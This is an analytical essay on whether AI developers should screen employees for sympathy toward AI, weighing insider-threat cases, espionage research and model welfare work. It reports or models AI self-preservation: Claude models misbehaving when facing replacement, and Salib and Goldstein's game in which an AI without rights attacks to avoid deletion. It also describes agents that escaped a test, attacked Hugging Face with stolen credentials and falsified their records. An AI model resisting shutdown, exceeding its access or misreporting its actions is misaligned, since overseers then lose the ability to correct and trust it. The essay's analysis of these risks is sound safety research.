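Some of this evidence is weak. The guide treats a low number of flagged employees as reassuring when vetting is thorough, but a company that barely vets its staff will also flag very few. The term "concerning behavior" is also vague. One developer might count an unexplained download and another a blog post, so a regulator couldn't meaningfully compare their totals. Rule-breaking is a better measure because regulators can check it against a written rule.

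Delaney and colleagues accept that even excellent personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They want companies to report on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description of the defences could help an attacker. Confidentiality is sensible, but it will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer that claims to ignore staff beliefs really does.

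### How far practice falls short

OpenAI has given its staff much broader access than the SL5 draft would allow. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report NDTV republished, that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in one large repository and much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size may once have discouraged some intruders, but AI agents can now search it.

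OpenAI told Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the main one does not contain the model weights. The company has also restricted access to sensitive research, and one source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Both these statements and the complaints could be true, since a company can guard its weights well and its research ideas badly. RAND explains in a report on protecting AI know-how that ideas are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while a company can keep weights in one place. Access control therefore protects better against a sympathiser who needs the weights to free a model than against a commercial spy who wants ideas.

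In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He was not authorised to enter the room, and OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after investigators think he put it there, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports. In November they told the court that his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI conversations from throughout September, and that many might include trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained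 ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the government had charged him only with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. A later defence filing said he had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November (The National, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026), and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

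Prosecutors have not settled on the engineer's motive. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) quotes them as writing that "his conduct is criminal" whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both. An employer could likewise set motive aside, because he had no legitimate reason to enter the room. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's rule about who could use the room failed to keep him out, and although a search quickly found one device, it took place after weeks of recording.

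Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, moved confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account for almost a year from May 2022. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

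Ding had founded an AI company in China, and prosecutors argued that he wanted to help the Chinese state as well as himself. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge found too little evidence for a rational jury to conclude that he knew or intended, during the months in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. At an 11-day trial with his files and business documents in evidence, prosecutors established what he took but not that part of his intent. A company interviewer trying to judge an engineer's loyalties would have much less evidence. But an alert about the first few transfers could have prompted Google to ask questions in 2022, whatever his plans were.

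Sympathy for AI plays no part in either case, or in the complaints about OpenAI's code. Two prosecutions are a tiny sample, and undetected insiders never reach court, so this doesn't show that sympathisers are harmless. But it does suggest that developers have plenty of ordinary security work that would be a better use of their time than asking staff about AI rights.

### Senior staff and judgement calls

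Access controls work less well against the people who design them. A head of security may decide which operations need two approvals, and a research director may decide which safety tests a model must pass. Someone has to have that authority, and their superiors may not understand the details well enough to question their choices.

Similarly, Delaney and colleagues expect that very capable, widely used AI models may eventually have both the means and the opportunity to cause harm, so arguments about safety will depend increasingly on the models' motives. The same reasoning applies to a senior employee who already has both. The SL5 draft also has this problem, because it lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify that the company's own secure buildings meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of such self-certification as an open question.

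Logs are also little help with judgement calls. A safety lead might have to decide whether an odd test result deserves a month of further study or a line in an appendix. The logs would record her choice, but not whether she weighed the evidence honestly. Competent colleagues often disagree about such decisions, so a poor one is not proof of bad faith.

A company can reduce its dependence on any one person's judgement by assigning different people to write and test each control, having a second reviewer record an opinion before seeing the first reviewer's, and asking outside evaluators to look at the same results. Delaney and colleagues recommend regular adversarial testing of controls and risk reports that include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. These measures apply to everyone, so they would also help with a safety lead who is overworked or whose shares will rise if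 the model comes out on time. They would probably not catch a respected expert who, for years, resolved every close question slightly in a model's favour.

This is the best remaining argument for taking beliefs into account, but it applies only to a handful of senior posts. Screening would be difficult there too, since the people in those posts usually write the screening policy or appoint whoever runs it. The board of directors would have to do the screening itself.

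### Asking about commitments

A middle course, based on the fitness argument, is to ask staff whether they will carry out a shutdown order instead of asking what they believe. No one appears to have proposed this for AI staff, so the idea is a reconstruction. The closest thing to it is the access agreement in the SL5 draft, which staff sign before they receive access and again at least once a year, promising to respect the limits on that access. A developer could add a clause about shutdown for the few jobs that involve it.

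Asking staff whether they would stop a model if instructed would identify some people whom a test of sympathy would miss. One engineer might hesitate because a hospital relies on the model, and another because stopping it would waste months of research. Sympathisers would probably be more likely than their colleagues to answer no, so the question would exclude a larger share of them, but anyone it excluded would have declined part of the job.

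A commitment to obey every instruction about a model would be dangerous, because a reckless executive might order someone to switch off the model's monitoring. The commitment should therefore cover only orders that come through the proper process, and require staff to refuse attempts to bypass it. An employee who objects to a particular shutdown should be able to say so in writing and step aside while a colleague carries it out.

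A dishonest employee would sign anyway. Regular shutdown drills would give the company better evidence, since it could see who acts promptly and whether the procedure works. But someone might comply in every drill and then refuse a real order because they thought it would kill something. The company should make sure that one person's refusal can't keep the model running.

Stopping a model in an emergency should not require dual authorisation. The official guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. A developer could require two people to agree before anyone copies the weights, but let any one of several trained operators stop the model. An operator might stop it by mistake or out of spite, which could be expensive, but the company can usually restart a model, whereas it cannot recall weights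 that have been copied outside the company.

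## The case that suspicion of sympathetic staff makes AI development less safe

Staff who sympathise with AI may help to keep humans safe. Some people favour AI rights because they expect them to prevent violent conflict between humans and machines. Others study model welfare and learn things that safety teams need to know. A developer that filtered out such people would lose their work and stop hearing their arguments. No author appears to have made this case about staff vetting, so it is a reconstruction from legal scholarship and from what welfare researchers do. Suspicion might also make other employees slower to report problems, which a later section examines.

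### Why an AI without rights might strike first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Peter Salib teaches law, Simon Goldstein is a philosopher, and both have roles at the Center for AI Safety, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI. They want these rights to protect humans. Their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious, because it concerns only what the AI would do to reach its goals.

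They imagine an AI that is roughly as capable as a person, can anticipate other people's plans, and wants something its owner does not. Under present law the AI is property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at will. The owner has a strong reason to do so, because an AI that shares 40% of the owner's goals is worth far less than a replacement that shares 80%. The AI can predict this, and it has a reason to resist because deletion would stop it from reaching its goal. It also has a reason to disable governments, because they would side with the owner. Threats of punishment would not deter the AI, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

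Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. They chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, and each cell below gives the AI's payoff first. A hostile move by humans means deleting, retraining or completely controlling the AI. When the AI is protected from deletion, a hostile move means exploiting its labour instead.

| AI's move | Humans' move | No rights | Protection from deletion | Contract rights |
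|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Hostile | 1,000; 1,000 | 1,000; 1,000 | 1,000; 1,000 |
| Attacks | Peaceful | 5,000; 0 | 5,000; 0 | 5,000; 0 |
| Does not attack | Hostile | 0; 5,000 | 1,500; 3,500 | 0; 5,000 |
| Does not attack | Peaceful | 3,000; 3,000 | 3,000; 3,000 | Over 5,000 each |

An AI with no rights does better by attacking, whether humans are hostile or peaceful. If humans are hostile, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they are peaceful, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked.

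Someone who pities AI systems might propose a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein think this would be unreliable. In the table it prevents an attack, because the AI prefers the 1,500 it gets by obeying to the 1,000 it gets by rebelling. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, and the arrangement would collapse. Because humans lose something whenever they honour the protection, an AI would also expect them to withdraw it eventually. Kindness would be dangerous too, because if humans stopped exploiting the AI, its best move would be to attack.

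Contracts between humans and AIs benefit both sides, and a court can enforce a small bargain, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. A peace treaty would be unenforceable because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future bargains. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have taken by force. Property rights let the AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue discourages people from threatening to destroy it to get better terms for themselves.

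### Limits of the argument for AI rights

Contract rights make peace possible in this model but don't guarantee it. A player who expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each side has to believe that the other intends to trade. Salib and Goldstein hope that a change in the law would signal this. They also leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more bargains are needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. With these payoffs, the expected total from trading would stay below 5,000 if there were more than a 0.06% chance after each bargain that trade would end for some other reason. Larger bargains would make a higher chance tolerable, but nobody knows how large they would be.

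The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In one review of the literature, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite.

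The scheme fails if human work becomes worthless to AIs. Salib and Goldstein think that could take a long time, because even an AI that did everything better than people might save its computing power for its most valuable tasks and pay people to do the rest. But if AIs ran short of something humans need to live, such as energy, keeping people alive might cost more than their work was worth.

Rights don't help against an AI too strong to fear humans either. Salib and Goldstein also expect them to make little difference for systems that humans can easily control, including, in their view, today's AI. They wrote before July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worry most about an AI of middling strength that uses its earnings to grow until it no longer needs to trade, and then attacks. They would therefore deny AIs broad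 privacy rights and the right to copy or improve themselves. Regulators could make AIs log how they use computing power and hand over copies of their weights. Humans might also build a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, so that an AI that attacked would lose something it values.

A vetting interviewer who asked whether AI systems should own property would flag Salib and Goldstein, along with any engineer they had persuaded. But someone who accepts their argument for AI rights has little reason to smuggle a model out. A copy running on a stranger's computer has no enforceable contracts, and its escape could start the conflict that the rights are meant to prevent. An employee who thought conflict was close and the law too slow might still make a private promise to a model. Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't support doing this, because an AI has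 little reason to believe a promise that no court will enforce.

### What model welfare staff do

Anthropic hired Kyle Fish in 2024 as its first full-time AI welfare researcher. Fish's task was to investigate whether models could matter morally and what protections might be appropriate, according to Fortune's *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about AI psychosis* (2025). Anthropic announced a wider research programme in April 2025.

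Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Fish, describes his work as the first systematic welfare assessment of a leading AI model. In several experiments, conversations drifted into mystical language, emojis and near silence, even when they had begun with hostility. Whatever causes this drift, a safety team needs to know when a model's behaviour changes in ways that the opening of a conversation would not predict. Fish put the chance that current models have some form of conscious experience at roughly 20%. A crude screen for sympathy could flag him because his job exists in case they do, even though he thinks they probably don't.

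In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations in its chat app when a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests, but told them not to do so when someone might be in danger. In November it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. One stated reason was safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that less threatening retirements would make this less likely. This reasoning resembles Salib and Goldstein's on a small scale, although a promise to keep weights is closer to the protection from deletion that they consider unreliable.

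*The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the non-profit Eleos AI Research works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences, wellbeing and consciousness. The post questions whether these interviews are like a pastry chef asking a croissant if it is flaky. One model recommended that Anthropic help users who had grown attached to a retiring model, and the company added advice for them to its support pages. In February 2026, after retiring Claude Opus 3, Anthropic gave it a blog because it had said in an interview that it would like to keep sharing its reflections.

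These tasks need different levels of access. An outsider can interview a released model through a chat window. Assessing a model before its release requires access to it while the company still keeps it secret. To check whether a model's reports about itself match what happens inside it, a researcher must read and sometimes alter its internal activity, which requires the weights or a tool that runs on them. A custodian with no opinion about welfare can keep retired weights.

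A developer that barred sympathisers from sensitive work would therefore do the most damage to its pre-release assessments and its study of models' internals. It could give those jobs to people who were certain that models feel nothing, but they would be less likely to want the work and might dismiss an odd result that a more open-minded colleague would pursue. Nobody has measured how much knowledge a company would lose. Letting welfare researchers work inside the SL5 draft's enclaves for model weights would be a better solution.

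### Where safety and welfare conflict

Concern for AI can conflict with human safety. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims conclude in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that the tension is moderately strong. Many safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans, because they involve constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration or death. For example, a tester who stages a false opportunity to escape deceives the model, and an engineer who retrains it may change its values. If models have interests that matter morally, such measures might wrong them.

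Long, Sebo and Sims want developers to look for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and to prepare ways to resolve the conflicts that remain. Some measures are easy to agree on. Storing the weights of retired models costs a large company little, and studying a model's apparent preferences helps predict its behaviour. It is harder to agree on tests that give a model a staged chance to escape. A researcher who gave great weight to welfare might argue for fewer of these tests, and the company would then know less about how its models behave when there is no sign of monitoring.

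Opponents of screening have to accept that not screening sympathetic staff has a real cost. But a company can check the logs of what staff type to its models to look for anyone who sabotages a test by secretly warning the model. Arguing in a meeting for fewer staged escapes is different, because that is part of what a company hires a welfare researcher to do.

### The objection that model welfare is itself dangerous

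In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Anthropic's competitor Microsoft AI, writes that treating models as possible moral patients (beings whose interests count morally) could make them impossible to control. He criticizes the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. It describes questions about Claude's moral status and consciousness as "deeply uncertain". According to the Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026), he also objects that the document calls for Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" if necessary and includes speculation about its future rights and pay.

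Suleyman thinks Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because it trains Claude to express doubt about its own inner life and then treats that doubt as a sign that it may have one. He also objects to training Claude to imitate human traits, because this makes it behave as if it had a self. He thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive, so calling the matter uncertain makes machine consciousness seem more plausible than it is. He told Reuters that teaching Claude it might deserve welfare would make it much harder to turn off (Business Standard, *Microsoft AI chief says Claude training risks making AI harder to control*, 2026). The same day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog the passage of the essay that rejects giving models "any entitlement to our welfare".

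In an August 2025 statement that Willison also quotes, Suleyman worried mainly that people would believe in the illusion of conscious AI and campaign for its rights, and he wanted developers to minimise the "markers of consciousness" in their products. By 2026 he was also worried about what the model itself might believe.

He is right that a model saying it might be conscious is weak evidence if its makers trained it to say so. His confidence that AIs are not conscious is harder to justify, since he admits that the science is unsettled. But his argument about control doesn't depend on that confidence, because a model that acted on a belief in its own rights could do great harm even if it felt nothing.

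Suleyman's main illustration is the Hugging Face attack, in which roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had built, used stolen credentials and falsified records of their actions. He asks readers to imagine agents that also believed humans were unfairly imprisoning them. By his own account, though, the agents in the attack were trying to raise a benchmark score, so the attack shows that AI can be dangerous without believing it has rights. It is unknown whether such a belief would have made the attack worse.

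Salib and Goldstein would expect a capable, misaligned AI to resist deletion regardless of what it had been told about rights, because deletion would stop it from reaching its goals. Suleyman maintains that AIs have no underlying motivations and should stay that way. If developers can build very capable systems that have no goals of their own, keeping talk of rights out of training removes an avoidable danger, but otherwise it leaves the main cause of conflict in place. A developer could test part of this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on moral status and one without, and comparing what they do when testers try to shut them down.

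Anthropic can reply that its constitution also forbids Claude from using deception, sabotage or escape to resist shutdown or retraining. A company would draw the same line between dissent and unauthorised action for its employees. Suleyman could answer that training may instil the grievance more firmly than the restraint against acting on it, and the same experiment would help test this.

Other replies concern what a developer would fail to notice. In *Mustafa Suleyman's seemingly conscious AI post*, an online discussion of Suleyman's 2025 essay, one commenter describes an AI's serious and sustained argument for its own consciousness as a "5-alarm fire for AI safety" and fears that a ban on such claims would hide the warning. Larissa Schiavo, whom *Industry Reacts to Microsoft’s Warning on ‘Seemingly Conscious AI’* lists among Suleyman's critics, argues that companies can pursue welfare and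 safety together, which is true of many measures but not of staged escapes.

Suleyman's remedy would keep some of this research. Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed* quotes his view that developers should keep speculation about an AI's inner life out of training but should assess it and publish it separately for public review. Some of the people willing to make those assessments will think that models might matter morally. In his view, Anthropic's staff acted in good faith and made a mistake through the proper process, and a check on their loyalty would not have prevented it.

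Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and call AI welfare "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. They take no position on whether an AI could have an inner life, but they argue that nobody can measure its welfare, because developers can train a model to express more or less distress, and researchers can choose a test that produces the result they prefer. When a safety measure fails, somebody may get hurt and the company finds out, but a welfare measure can fail without anything else changing.

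Xiao and colleagues also fear that companies will use AI welfare as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor has to probe a model's internal states, and a company could refuse by claiming that probing harms the model. It could also excuse a defect as the model's authentic preference. Neither excuse requires a disloyal employee, since a cynical executive with no sympathy for AI would have as much reason as anyone to use it. They would therefore bar developers from citing welfare as a reason to limit transparency. Regulators could apply that rule without asking about anyone's beliefs.

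### Giving welfare staff a voice without control

A company could let welfare researchers advise without letting them act. Nobody appears to have worked out such an arrangement in detail, but Anthropic's practice is a partial example. It promised to interview models before retiring them, but did not promise to do what they asked.

Researchers could question any model, including unreleased ones, and study its internals inside the secure enclave that holds its weights. They could recommend that the company keep a model, change a test or let a model refuse a task. A safety or product committee would decide and record its reasons. The researchers could not alter training data, monitoring or access rights, or delay an emergency shutdown or an outside audit. The same limits would apply to a researcher who dismissed the whole subject.

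The arrangement is hardest to maintain in training. Anthropic's constitution discusses moral status, and the people who know most about that subject may be the people Suleyman would least want to write it. A developer could let them comment on drafts and have someone else decide the final wording. Interviews could also affect training. If the company later trained a model on the transcripts, a question about whether its predecessor feared deletion could influence how the new model talks about itself. The company should keep transcripts out of training data unless someone outside the welfare team approves their use.

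A researcher advising a committee may also mislead it by exaggerating a model's distress, a claim the committee has no way to check. Xiao and colleagues describe this difficulty. The committee could ask for predictions that it can test. The researcher would predict how often the model will try to avoid a shutdown, rather than report that it dreads one, and safety testers would run the trial. The result would show whether the interviews help to predict behaviour, though not whether the model feels anything.

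If a developer ignores its researchers' advice, they may take their case elsewhere, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine did in 2022 when he told the press that a chatbot was sentient. Answering each recommendation in writing would give researchers some reason to keep using the proper process.

If Salib and Goldstein are right that peace between humans and AIs depends on credible promises, a team could do harm by making promises it lacks the authority to keep. If a researcher assures a model that nobody will delete it and then cannot prevent the deletion, later models that learn of this will have a reason to distrust humans. Welfare staff should therefore leave promises to the company, which can make them publicly, as Anthropic did about the weights of retired models. The company can leave those weights with custodians who answer to its security team.

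## Whether beliefs predict betrayal

The case for screening depends on sympathisers being more likely than their colleagues to betray the company, but no known study has compared the two groups. The closest evidence is about spies, saboteurs and government employees suspected of communism, who all differ from AI engineers in ways that affect the comparison.

### What moved American spies

Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. She used a database of espionage cases kept by the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), an American defence body. She grouped the offenders by when they began and gave each person's only or main motive.

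| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wish to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 9% | 3% | 1% |

"Divided loyalties" here means putting a commitment to another country or a cause, such as communism, before the United States. Guideline A of the American clearance rules also covers this. Over the whole period, divided loyalties were the main motive for 52 people, a quarter of the total, while money was the main motive for about half.

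Some people do betray an employer because of their beliefs. Kendall Myers, a State Department officer, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution, and they took no money. Herbig counts 24 offenders who acted from ideology or divided loyalty and neither sought nor received payment. The database may undercount such spies because they leave no unexplained cash for investigators to trace.

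The rise since 1990 is harder to interpret. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. She also widened her categories to include leaks, economic espionage and breaches of export law, which may account for some of the rise.

Press reports on PERSEREC's previous edition, from 2008, gave more dramatic figures. The Washington Times (2008) reported that ideology or foreign allegiance was the only or main motive of 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990, compared with 10 for money. Washingtonian reported that divided loyalty as a sole motive had risen from 20% to 57%. The 57% cannot be a share of all 37 spies, because 17 of 37 is 46%. Herbig warned that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to establish a trend.

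Most of the newer spies also seem to have been loyal to a country rather than an idea. According to the abstract of PERSEREC's 2008 edition, offenders since 1990 were more likely to be naturalised citizens with foreign attachments. *A Spy's Motivation*, a news report reposted by History News Network, distinguishes patriotic from ideological loyalty and attributes the change to patriotic loyalty. *The Big Breach*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, describes ideological spies as rare since Cuba recruited Kendall Myers in the late 1970s. An engineer who believes in AI succession is more like a communist spy than one with family in the country he spies for, so the 35% in Herbig's table probably overstates the share of relevant spies.

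Motives are also hard to classify. Herbig's coders worked from published sources and did not interview the spies, and she calls their ranking of motives subjective. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, said he did it for the money, but that he wanted money because having it showed he was not a failure. A coder could reasonably have classified his motive as recognition.

### The missing comparison group

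Herbig's figures give the share of spies who acted from conviction, but an employer needs to know the share of people with a given conviction who become spies. That share cannot be calculated from a list of offenders, because the list excludes people who held the same beliefs and never offended.

A list of spies can't show whether a belief predicts betrayal unless we also know how common the belief is among comparable staff. Suppose believers make up a quarter of offenders. If 10% of comparable staff hold the belief, a believer is three times as likely to offend as a nonbeliever. If only 2.5% hold it, a believer is 13 times as likely. If 25% hold it, believers are no more likely to offend than anyone else.

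This gap affects other warning signs too. A list of spies with debts or drinking problems is little use for judging risk unless someone also counts the people with the same problems who kept their employers' secrets.

### Grievance and sabotage

An employee who disabled a model's monitoring would be a saboteur rather than a spy, and research on saboteurs emphasises anger at work much more than research on spies does. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), produced for the United States Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which insiders used computers with the main aim of harming an organisation or a particular person.

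A specific event or series of events triggered 92% of the attacks. Usually the insider had lost a job, quarrelled with an employer, or been demoted or transferred. About 85% of the insiders already had a grievance, nearly always about work, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of incidents. One system administrator at a defence manufacturer, who resented his shrinking role, moved the company's critical software onto one server and bullied a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusing his coworkers, code he had planted deleted the software. The company put the damage at over $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

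Of the reported motives, dissatisfaction with company policy, at 12%, comes closest to a matter of principle, and even that may have been a personal complaint. But Keeney and colleagues left out cases in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, so their sample was likely to contain many cases of revenge. It might have excluded someone who copied model weights to free a model.

Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not be representative because many organisations don't disclose such incidents. In *Insider Threats*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that the researchers could study only attacks that somebody had noticed, and that a disrupted network is much easier to notice than a theft. An evaluator who quietly left a bad result out of a safety report would be even harder to notice.

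A follow-up paper, *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008), analysed the 30 cases with the fullest records. All 30 insiders had expected something they did not get, such as a promotion, a bonus or free use of the company's network. Almost all had already worried supervisors or colleagues, for example through fights, absences or drug use. The paper concludes that stressful events, including the employer's sanctions, made sabotage more likely.

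If that is right, belief-based screening could create some of the risk it is meant to remove. An engineer who loses access to the weights because of an essay on AI rights has suffered something close to a demotion, and may think it unjust. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and Moore and colleagues say their findings cannot be generalised with any confidence. The 30 cases also have no comparison group, so they don't show how often people who are late for work and argue with colleagues go on to sabotage anything. Plenty never do.

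The same research partly supports those who would rather control access. In 93% of the 30 cases, the insider exploited weak access controls, such as a colleague's unlocked computer or an account the company had failed to close. Stronger controls might have stopped many of these attacks, whatever had made the insider angry.

### Fuchs, Hall and Oppenheimer

The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel, because it gave a small group of scientists access to a dangerous technology, and some of them had strong political convictions.

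Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service had reports of his politics, but officials cleared him for secret work, and the Americans relied on that clearance when he joined the atomic bomb project. From 1944 he worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, where he gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950.

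Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in 1944, so investigators had little past to examine. They cleared him, and later that year he approached the Soviets himself. Long afterwards, he said he had done it because he feared what would happen if only America had the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s, when the government released decrypted Soviet messages.

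J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, had communist friends and relatives. Security officers objected to clearing him in 1943, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, ordered them to do it. Nobody has shown that he passed on secrets. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance, citing his associations and his conduct, which included lying to security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets. The Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in 2022 because the commission had followed an unfair process and broken its own rules.

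A strict rule against communists and their close associates would have kept out Fuchs, but it would probably have missed Hall, and it would have excluded the project's director.

Even so, the history of Los Alamos is good evidence that beliefs can matter. The Soviet spies known to have worked there were communists or sympathisers, and officials had a record of Fuchs's politics but chose to discount this warning. According to War on the Rocks, hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they thought communism offered humanity a brighter future. The American Communist Party had about 75,000 members at its peak in the 1940s, and many others joined and left. Even 500 spies would have been only 1 in 150 members. A party member was therefore much more likely to spy than an average American, but more than 99% of members did not, though many of them never had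 a secret to pass on.

Communism also had a powerful state behind it, whose officers looked for sympathisers in useful jobs and told them what to steal. Part of the danger in the 1940s came from that recruitment. Successionism has no such state, so the risk communists posed does not carry over directly to people with unusual opinions about AI.

### The loyalty programme of 1947

After the Second World War, the United States government tried belief-based screening on a very large scale. In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty investigations of the executive branch's civilian staff. He conceded in the preamble to *Executive Order 9835* (1947) that the loyalty of "by far the overwhelming majority" of them was beyond question.

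The early results supported him. By March 1948 loyalty boards had reviewed more than 420,000 employees, investigated 399 further and found 8 cases of disloyalty, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports a later count by Attorney General Tom Clark, in which 2,110,521 employees had been found loyal and 6,344 had needed further investigation by the FBI. Of those 6,344, 883 resigned before a hearing and 44 had the same name as a suspect. The boards had decided 1,092 cases and judged 59 employees disloyal.

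Between 1947 and 1956 the government screened over five million workers. An estimated 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned, according to a history quoted in the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. That is about one dismissal for every 1,850 people screened.

The programme does not appear to have found any spies, though there were some in the government. Seth Richardson, who chaired the board that oversaw it, told senators in 1950 that the investigations had not turned up a single case of espionage. In 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee who was working for the Soviet Union, but it had identified her from decrypted Soviet messages. Joseph Petersen, a government codebreaker, had been "cleared for loyalty under Truman", according to *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, a press article of the time. He turned out to have given secrets to the Netherlands,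 an American ally, so a search for communists was unlikely to catch him.

In 1951 Truman made dismissal easier by letting boards act on a reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty, rather than requiring reasonable grounds to believe the employee was disloyal. *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the employee. A lower threshold lets boards remove more people, but it doesn't help them distinguish spies from employees who once attended a suspect meeting.

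Handler (2026), working from archives, describes how the programme's review board developed standards of evidence and gave accused employees the right to notice and to a lawyer. An AI developer that judged its staff by their beliefs would also have to decide how much evidence was enough, with no experience of doing so.

Defenders of the programme could say that it deterred people from spying, or that some of the 12,000 who resigned had something to hide. Defectors had also exposed many Soviet agents in 1945, so by 1947 there may have been few left in government. These points are reasonable, and the surviving totals cannot settle them because the government left no similar workforce unscreened for comparison. But if few spies were left, almost everyone who lost a job because of the programme was harmless. A developer with a handful of would-be offenders among thousands of staff would have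 the same problem.

### How good the evidence is

Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Paul Martin once ran the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They add that practitioners are still struggling to find valid and reliable signs that someone is becoming an insider threat.

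Martin and Mercer say that narcissism and other "dark" personality traits are associated with only a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. If such alarming traits raise the risk only slightly, a developer should be wary of assuming that an opinion about AI rights raises it a great deal. A defender of screening could reply that ideology differs from personality, and that communism mattered more than narcissism at Los Alamos. That may be true, but one wartime laboratory provides little evidence for a hiring policy.

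Martin and Mercer also say that most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining, rather than infiltrating them deliberately. Hall, for example, seems to have decided to help the Soviets only once he was at Los Alamos and knew what he was building. A question at a job interview would come too early to catch someone like him. An AI developer could ask again every year, but by then employees would know the consequences of a wrong answer.

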